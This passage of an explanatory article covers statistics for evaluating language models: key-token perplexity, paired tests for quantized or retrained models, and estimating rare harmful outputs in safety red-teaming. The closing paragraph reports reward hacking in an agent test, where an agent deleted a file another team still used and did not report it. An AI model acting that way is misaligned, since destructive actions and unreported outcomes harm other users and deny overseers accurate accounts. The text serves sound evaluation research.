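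LongPPL has the opposite weakness, since general language ability also helps a model predict key tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control called ShortPPL, computed on tokens that the reference model predicts better from nearby text alone. Averaging the weights of several recent versions of a model improved both scores, so better use of distant text could not fully explain the improvement. In the same paper, RULER scores generally rose as LongPPL fell during the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

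### Training on key tokens

Fang and colleagues applied the same idea to training. Their LongCE loss, which Lindqvist and Orvieto later adapted, multiplies each token's ordinary loss by a weight:

weight = min(P(token | full context) / P(token | last K tokens), 5)

A token that the distant text makes three times as probable counts three times as much as one whose probability doesn't change. The model being trained computes the probabilities with and without the distant text, so the method needs no separate reference model.

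LongCE was tested by adapting Llama-2-7B to inputs of 32,000 tokens. In the most favourable setting, after 200 training steps on books, it scored higher than ordinary training on LongEval (46% against 24%), RULER (49.7 against 42.7) and LongBench (28.2 against 26.9). Both methods averaged 36.9 on six tests of short-text ability. On Mistral-7B, however, LongCE changed RULER scores by no more than 0.6 points in either direction. It also increased training time by 79%, although a faster version reduced the increase to 36%.

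### How rare is long-context dependence?

In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a long-short difference above 2. The second threshold reduces the share further. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both thresholds and found that documents of about 13,300 tokens contained an average of 78 key tokens, or 0.6%.

The second study by Hu and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they doubled the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53% to 55% of tokens became more probable. When they doubled it from 32,000 to 64,000, the share was still 40% to 45%. They concluded that a large part of the text benefits from distant context, not just a few tokens.

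But they counted every increase, however small, and 35% to 42% of tokens became less probable in the second case. Extra text seems to make most tokens slightly more or less probable. The average loss fell by only about 0.009 nats, which a gain of 2 nats on fewer than one token in 200 would produce. The study did not show that a small number of tokens provided most of the gain, but its figures are compatible with that.

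Hu and colleagues also found that the models became more confident as the context grew, even when their most probable token was wrong. They suggest this may partly explain why perplexity keeps falling. If so, some of the small gains may not come from information in the distant text.

The frequency of long-context dependence therefore depends on how large an improvement has to be to count and on what counts as distant. Fang and colleagues mention K = 64 as an example when they define the method. A name from the previous paragraph could count as distant at that setting, but not at K = 4,096. A strict definition suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a fact 20,000 tokens back. It is poorly suited to testing whether a model picks up an author's style, because doing so might make thousands of tokens slightly more predictable without making any of them a key token.

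### Unstable scores

A strict definition of key tokens leaves few tokens to measure. In their work on hybrid architectures, Qiao and colleagues found that LongPPL was often unstable on documents with fewer than 10 key tokens, occasionally jumping to extremely large values. They dropped these documents, reducing their set from 10,000 to 8,898.

The jumps come from the exponential in the formula. If a model gives one key token a probability of one in a million instead of predicting it perfectly, the document's LongPPL is multiplied by about 1.2 when the document has 78 key tokens, by 4 when it has 10, and by 16 when it has 5. Dropping the same documents for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining documents rely more heavily on distant text. An evaluator could instead pool the key tokens of all documents before averaging, so that a document with only five would have little influence.

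The same study compared seven model designs. Their ordinary loss curves nearly coincided, while LongPPL showed large differences early in training. Qiao and colleagues measured ordinary loss on web documents that averaged only 498 tokens, which offer almost no opportunity to use distant text. The loss could not have revealed a difference in that ability, so the comparison is not clear evidence of dilution.

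### The choice of reference model

LongPPL measures a model only on tokens that another model has selected, and changing the selector can change the ranking. With Qwen2-72B as the reference, Mistral-7B had a LongPPL of 2.68 and Qwen2-7B had 2.99. With Mistral Large 2 as the reference, the order reversed, with Mistral-7B at 3.49 and Qwen2-7B at 2.73. In both cases, the model from the other family had the better (lower) score. Differences between tokenizers may contribute, because Fang and colleagues have to match key tokens across models that divide the text differently. LongPPL still correlated strongly with benchmarks for all three reference models, so it seems better suited to separating good models from poor ones than to ranking close competitors.

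Using each model to select its own key tokens does not solve the problem. When Fang and colleagues tried this, eight of the nine models scored between 1.64 and 1.75. A model that selects tokens it predicts well will score well on them, and a model that rarely benefits from distant text can select fewer. LongCE can use the model's own selections because they only guide training and are not used to compare models.

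An outside reference model also limits what LongPPL can detect. In the invented example, "Bergen" depended on the list of towns, but the token was excluded because the reference model still predicted it poorly. If a stronger model could work out which town was next, its LongPPL score would not reflect that ability. An 8-billion-parameter reference is therefore a questionable choice for comparing much more capable models.

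### Short reasoning texts

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LongPPL was a worse predictor of accuracy after training than ordinary perplexity. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on solutions to school mathematics problems written in 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations. Before training, they measured the model's ordinary perplexity and LongPPL on each style. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy after training, where a positive value means lower perplexity predicted higher accuracy. The correlation for LongPPL was 0.60 with K = 64 and 0.62 with K = 256.

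Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for a long-context correction to help. That can only be part of the reason, since eight of the 14 styles averaged more than 256 tokens. With only 14 styles, chance may also explain some of the gap. LongPPL was designed to compare how well different models use a long document, whereas this experiment compared training texts for one model, and familiar wording throughout a solution may well make it easier to learn from.

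An evaluator does not need to select key tokens if the test includes questions with known answers. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) computes perplexity only on the answers to 950 LongBench questions about documents averaging some 17,000 tokens. This method needs no reference model or thresholds, but people must first write the questions, work that perplexity on ordinary books had seemed to make unnecessary.

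## Comparing a model with a modified version of itself

Developers have to compare a model with a modified version of itself, for example after compressing it to save memory, training it further or adding text to its input. The two versions usually agree on most questions, and the target phenomenon is the few answers that change between right and wrong. An evaluator can recognise a relative clause or an ambiguous pronoun by reading the test items, but can find these changes only by running both versions.

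Suppose a model and its modified version answer the same 1,000 questions. The modified version gets 30 questions right that the original got wrong, and 25 wrong that the original got right. Accuracy rises by 0.5 percentage points, although 55 answers have changed in correctness. McNemar's test gives (30 − 25)²/55, or 0.45, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

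In the dilution formula, f is 5.5% and d is 5/55, or about 9 points. A targeted set of only the 55 changed items would remove the dilution, but the difference would still be only 9 points because the 25 losses cancel 25 of the 30 gains. This cancellation is visible only if the evaluator reports gains and losses separately. Accuracy would also have risen by 0.5 points if five answers had become right and none had become wrong.

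### Why few answers change and why the changes cancel

The best-studied modification is quantization. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, which developers usually store in 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the model needs roughly a quarter of the memory. The rounding slightly shifts the model's score for each possible answer. The model's answer changes only if the shift exceeds the gap between the two highest scores, so rounding rarely changes the answer when one option scores far above the others.

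*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes this mathematically for reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses. If the original gap is m and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a change is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 50% when there is no gap, 16% when the gap is σ and 2.3% when it is 2σ. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the changes occurred where the gap was less than 2σ.

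Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, which therefore change more often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. They also report that a changed wrong answer has slightly better than a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

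The chance must be much higher than that. If a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, then at these rates 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. For gains to match losses, 30 of those 53, or 57%, have to become right. This is plausible, because when a model narrowly prefers a wrong option, the right one is often the runner-up. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another also raised their MMLU total by 43%, which is close to the 38% that the remaining 23 changes would add in this example.

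In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses among fixed options, with a 4-bit version of the same model on 31,275 questions. The 4-bit version missed 436 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered about 430 that the original had missed. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of six correct answers.

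But gains and losses do not always balance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. A 4-bit version changed the correctness of 12.6% of answers and lowered accuracy by 1.73 points, a highly statistically significant drop. An 8-bit version changed the correctness of 8.7% of answers with practically no effect on accuracy. The number of changes alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has become worse.

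Researchers disagree about how much such changes matter when accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should reproduce the original's behaviour, and they found that models with many changed answers also did worse in open-ended conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that 1.3% to 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong even when they only reran the original model or moved it to different software or hardware. A gain makes up for an equal loss for someone who always asks new questions, but it may not for a company whose software depends on particular answers.

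### Planning a test of 4-bit quantization

A report that quantization "preserves" accuracy may mean only that the test was too small to detect a loss. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, therefore propose that evaluators calculate the minimum detectable effect before they run the test. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, their formula is:

minimum detectable effect ≤ 2.80 × √(ρ/m)

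Here m is the number of items that both versions answer, and ρ is an assumed upper limit on the share of discordant items. The formula is the sample-size formula from the first section solved for the difference, without the small D² term. Leaving out that term makes the threshold slightly cautious. If ρ is 10%, the threshold is 8.9 points for 100 items and 4.0 points for 500. If ρ is 5%, the threshold for 500 items is 2.8 points. The evaluator states these values in advance, keeps the result for every item, and afterwards raises the threshold if the measured disagreement exceeded the assumed limit.

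Zhuang and colleagues piloted the method on four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, comparing the 16-bit version of each with a version in NF4, a 4-bit format. Each version answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 differences was a 3.2-point loss by OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. This is above the 2.8-point threshold but below the 4.0-point one, so the conclusion depends on the disagreement rate, which they could not measure because they had not kept the results for individual items. Kübler and colleagues measured a rate of 12.6% for a 4-bit model, which suggests that 10% is the safer assumption. Under that assumption, the pilot did not establish a loss.

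The two 7-billion-parameter models lost 0.4 to 0.8 points on every benchmark. The consistent direction is suggestive, but the eight results come from only two models, so they aren't independent. At 10% disagreement, a test would need about 12,000 questions to reliably detect a loss of 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues had twice that many and clearly detected a 0.79-point loss in another compressed model.

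Zhuang and colleagues also found that changing the prompt's wording moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, often more than quantization did. Each score came from only 50 questions, so a 10-point difference is five answers. The finding is still a good reason to use the same prompt for both versions.

### Separating real changes from random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one answer from each version can't show whether a particular question has become harder. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs of the same model will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1−p). This is 50% for a question the model gets right half the time, and 18% for one it gets right nine times in ten.

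The remedy is to ask each version the same question many times and compare the success rates. If the old version is right 45 times out of 50 and the new one 25 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A drop from 27 to 24 could easily happen by chance.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied this method to three OpenAI models in July and August 2026. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 900 public test items 50 times. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Xu and Wu analysed each upgrade in three steps:

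1. For each item, they compared the two counts of right answers with Fisher's exact test, adjusted to limit false alarms across many items.
2. They called a significant change reliable only if the success rate had moved by at least 20 points.
3. They randomly reassigned each item's 100 answers to the two versions and repeated the analysis 1,000 times, to see how many reliable changes chance would produce. It produced practically none.

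| Upgrade | Test | Change in accuracy | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
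| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row in the table has reliable changes in both directions. On IFBench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 but became reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. The last three rows reuse the same answers, so the table does not contain nine independent results.

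Scoring rules also affect what counts as a loss. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point decline on IFBench shrank to 0.04 points under a looser rule that ignored surface formatting. A person might not mind the formatting differences, but a program that needs an exact format would fail.

Xu and Wu then checked what an evaluator would have seen with one answer per version. Across the 2,700 comparisons of an item between two versions, the single answer changed in correctness 396 times, but only 207 of these changes matched a reliable change in the same direction. For 232 of the 457 reliable changes, the single answers showed no change. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found similar problems in smaller open models. A single answer with the randomness turned off missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

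These shares are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that at least one of the models got right only some of the time. MMLU-Pro failed their screening because only 2 of 30 trial questions met this condition. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found no reliable change on 79% of them.

Even with 50 answers per version, an evaluation can reliably detect only large changes on a single item. A success rate near 50% has to move by about 28 points for an 80% chance of detection, even before adjusting for testing many items. With 10 answers per version, it has to move by about 60 points.

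### Different problems reveal gains and losses

A modified model can lose only problems the original solved and gain only problems it failed, so the test set limits which changes an evaluator can see. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this in a study of self-training, where a model learns from its own solutions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for three rounds, with 256 mathematics problems in each. One method, STaR, kept solutions whose final answer matched the known answer. Another kept solutions that agreed with the most common of eight answers.

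The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem at each stage. They counted a problem as initially solved if the untrained model got it right at least half the time. A solved problem counted as lost if its success rate fell below 41%, and an unsolved problem counted as gained if its rate reached 59%. The gap between the thresholds kept small fluctuations from counting as changes.

The untrained model solved about 170 of 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard benchmark, so this set could show losses but few gains. It solved only eight of 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, so that set could show many gains but at most eight losses. The researchers had predicted that majority voting would do more damage where the vote was less reliable. When they trained the model on these AIME problems, the most common answer was right only 26% to 30% of the time, yet the model still solved all eight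 problems it had solved before training.

They therefore built a third set from problems of medium difficulty. The untrained model attempted 10,999 other MATH problems eight times each and solved 1,611 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept the 1,163 closest to the middle of that range and measured them again with 128 new attempts each. This time the model counted as solving 711 problems and failing 452, so it had room to both lose and gain. The second measurement matters because some problems land in the middle range by luck on the first eight attempts. If those attempts were the baseline, a return to the usual success rate would look like a gain or a loss.

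To find out how many changes would appear without any training, they evaluated the untrained model again in the same way. This gives a measured null: the model is the same in both runs, so every change is a measurement error. With one answer per problem and the randomness turned off, the untrained model appeared to gain 6 MATH-500 problems and lose 9. Most of these changes came from the server processing several requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. On the set of 1,163 problems, single answers changed on 18.9%, while the method with 128 answers registered changes on 0.8%.

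| Training | Problems gained | Problems lost | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| None (typical result over four evaluations) | 10 | 8 | |

STaR therefore raised the average by 5.6 points while losing 15% of the problems that the model had solved. In more than half of each method's losses, the success rate changed more than it did on any problem in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, which suggests that these problems had not merely slipped below the threshold.

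The results do not show which method is safer. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds on 175 of the problems, majority voting lost more problems than it gained in two of three runs, while STaR gained more than it lost in all three.

The set of 1,163 problems also can't show how much a model forgets in ordinary use, because the researchers filled it with problems on which results could easily change. It contains no problems that were previously out of reach, so it can't show whether training enables a model to solve them. To test that, the researchers returned to AIME, which had 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training reliably improved results on at most two of these in any run, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11. The difference between the two methods was not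 significant on just the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

It was also important here to measure how much the results changed without any training. One existing method counts a new ability whenever a model solves a problem at least once after failing all its earlier attempts. When the researchers evaluated the untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed in the first evaluation. The method would count these as new abilities.

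### Irrelevant text before a question

Changing only the input can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. On each benchmark, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

They collected 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. They then averaged the size of the changes in success rate, ignoring their direction. This average is above zero even if the text has no effect, because two random sets of 20 answers rarely contain the same number of correct answers. To correct for this, they repeatedly drew two sets from the answers without extra text, measured the average difference between them and subtracted it from the original average.

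GPT-4.1's results on MMLU-Pro show the cancellation most clearly. Its average accuracy did not change, but after the correction, its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

The highest figures in the study are less clear examples of a hidden effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest average movement, 13.6 points on the science benchmark GPQA, but its overall accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, which an ordinary evaluation would have revealed. Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall on the worst-affected tenth, 53.2 points, and its overall accuracy on the same benchmark fell by 3.0 points.

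On MMLU-Pro, the affected questions were different for each model, with an average correlation of zero between models. An evaluator therefore can't collect the affected questions once and use them as a targeted set for every model. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure, as one would expect if narrow preferences are easily overturned. But the correlation was only 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate answers to measure uncertainty and change, so uncertainty only weakly predicts which questions will be affected.

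Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first, and reasoning reduced the effect. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the average movement fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4.

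## Harmful outputs that almost never appear in testing

One answer per question can also mislead in safety testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone sends it again. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 1,000, and another to one in 10,000. An evaluator sends each model 520 such requests. The first model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers, and the second has a 95% chance. More often than not, both score 100%, even though the first gives harmful answers ten times as often.

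When a phenomenon is rare among inputs, as ambiguous pronouns are, an evaluator can remove most of the dilution by selecting relevant inputs. Here all the inputs are already relevant, but harmful outputs are still rare, and the two models differ by only 0.09 percentage points.

### What a clean result proves

An evaluator who sees no harmful answers can still put an upper limit on the model's harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1−p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A model with a rate above 3/n would give no harmful answers in less than 5% of such tests, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No harmful answers in 300 independent trials gives a bound of 1%, and none in 3,000 gives 0.1%. A single harmful answer raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

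Kaur (2026) applied the rule to public AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a software-security company. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 5,700 per million such requests.

A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as the harm gets rarer. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that. A clean run on 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one, so it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The table extends Kaur's calculation to rarer harms.

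| Harm rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Factor by which a clean run favours half that rate | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that an evaluator can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. At that limit, if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by less than a factor of two. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

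Kaur also reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer. A model with that rate should give about five harmful answers, so seeing only one also suggests that the true rate is lower, as Kaur acknowledges. At 0.1%, one harmful answer instead favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than a clean run favours the lower one.

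### Bounding one model and comparing two

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes many more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate of harmful answers. Kaur assumed that the old model answers 1% of harmful requests and the new one 0.5%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% statistical power takes about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and about 4,700 with a two-sided test. If a single model answers none of 299 harmful requests, that is enough to put a 1% upper bound on its rate.

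The comparison needs thousands of prompts because only the failures show a difference. With 3,700 prompts, the old model fails about 37 times on average and the new one about 18 times. The gap between those counts has a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone, so a smaller test could easily miss the difference.

Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but evaluators can send both models the same prompts and compare the results in pairs. By the formula for paired comparisons, this could reduce the number of prompts needed for a two-sided test to about 1,600 if the new model failed only on prompts where the old one also failed. Pairing would reduce the number almost not at all if the two models rarely failed on the same prompts.

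At these assumed rates, Kaur estimated that eight public test suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect the halving. The lowest and highest figures come from suites that are not designed to elicit harmful answers. XSTest (15%) uses 250 safe prompts to check whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench (59%) consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. AdvBench and HarmBench, which are designed to elicit harm, had 23% and 19% power. For a much more common harm, with a rate of 8%, half the suites had adequate power.

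The harm rates in these calculations are assumed, not measured on any of the suites, and the calculations treat prompts as independent. For prompts written from shared templates, Kaur gives the standard correction of dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate after a run with no harmful outputs would then be roughly 2% instead of 0.57%, though Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate.

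An evaluator also has to decide whether each prompt or each response counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If a prompt counted whenever at least one response was harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so they would experience the rate per response.

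### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single response can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, to five small open models without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

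| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered five of the 313 requests harmfully in the ordinary test, so they looked equally safe. After 10,000 samples, the number of requests they had answered harmfully differed by about 32. That difference is significant by McNemar's test no matter how many requests the models disagreed on.

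At first Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more. Such a reversal can happen when one model has a relatively high chance of answering harmfully on a few requests and the other has a small chance on many. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model A answers 70 harmfully with a probability of one in 1,000 each, and model B answers 10 harmfully with a probability of one in 10 each. With one sample per request, model B gives one harmful answer on average and model A gives 0.07. With 10,000 samples per request, model A has answered nearly all of its 70 requests harmfully at least once, compared with 10 for model B.

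Each ranking is right for a different kind of use. If people send each request once, model B causes about 14 times as much harm as model A. Model A is worse against an attacker who can send the same request thousands of times and needs only one success, because many more requests eventually work on it. The percentages after 10,000 samples overstate the risk in ordinary use, because a request counts in full even if the model refused it 9,999 times.

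### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and even a sample that large gives imprecise estimates of very small probabilities. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrected for the alteration. For a request c, let p(x|c) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x|c) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's harm probability is:

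estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(x)·p(x|c)/q(x|c) over the k answers

The ratio p/q gives each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration has inflated its probability. An invented example with only three possible answers shows how this works:

| Answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight p/q | Typical count in 100 samples | Count × weight, harmful answers only |
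|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 40 | 0.008 |
| Harmful answer 2 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.4 | not needed | 40 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.010. Dividing by 100 samples gives 0.0001, which is exactly the original model's chance of giving either harmful answer. An evaluator who sampled from the original model would need 10,000 answers, on average, to see one harmful answer.

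The method is correct on average for any altered model that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it is efficient only if the two models tend to cause harm in similar ways. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, which the original model gives with a probability of 0.0001 and the altered model with a probability of only 0.001, so its weight is 0.1. In about 90% of runs with 100 samples, this answer will not appear and the estimate will be half the true risk. In most of the remaining runs, it will appear once and raise the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the true value.

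Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It could also estimate how often flattery and invented facts appeared in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. However, they left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harm, so the comparison does not check the smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

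The more efficient estimates made it practical to test how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's harm probability rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording, and Phi-4's rose from about one in a million to 19%. These are the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording changes less, but they show that the harm probability for one wording can be a poor guide to the probability for another.

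### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A safety test may contain 1,000 requests, while users of a popular model send billions, and the riskiest of those may be far riskier than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use a small sample of requests to predict the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

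Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each test request, the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. Extend the line to the rarity of the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

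The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. The line implies that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same ratio with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a harm probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for 100,000.

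To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They sent these to several versions of Claude and compared the forecasts with the worst request in larger sets. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest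 scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so the researchers also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword specific to each substance. They made forecasts only where no request in the small sample had a harm probability of 50% or more. In three out of four of these cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request in the larger set would exceed 50%.

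The forecasts rely on ten requests, so a different test sample can change them considerably. A small sample may also contain no requests from the extreme tail, where the straight line is supposed to hold. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their approach once they learn what a model refuses. The largest sets in the study were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

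Angell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to accurately predict the worst harm probabilities in the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so many requests in the 70% were variants of ones in the 30%. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

A developer who looks only at the worst request can underestimate the total risk. If each of a million daily requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, no single request looks dangerous, but the model gives one harmful answer a day on average.

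### Tests in which failures are common

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by finding situations in which unsafe models fail often, and much more often than safe ones. Kaur imagines a skilled attacker who succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then favours the safe model by a factor of nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output would give when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attacker also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attack favours the safe model only by a factor of 1.5.

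*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test that separates models clearly. It measures reward hacking, or satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

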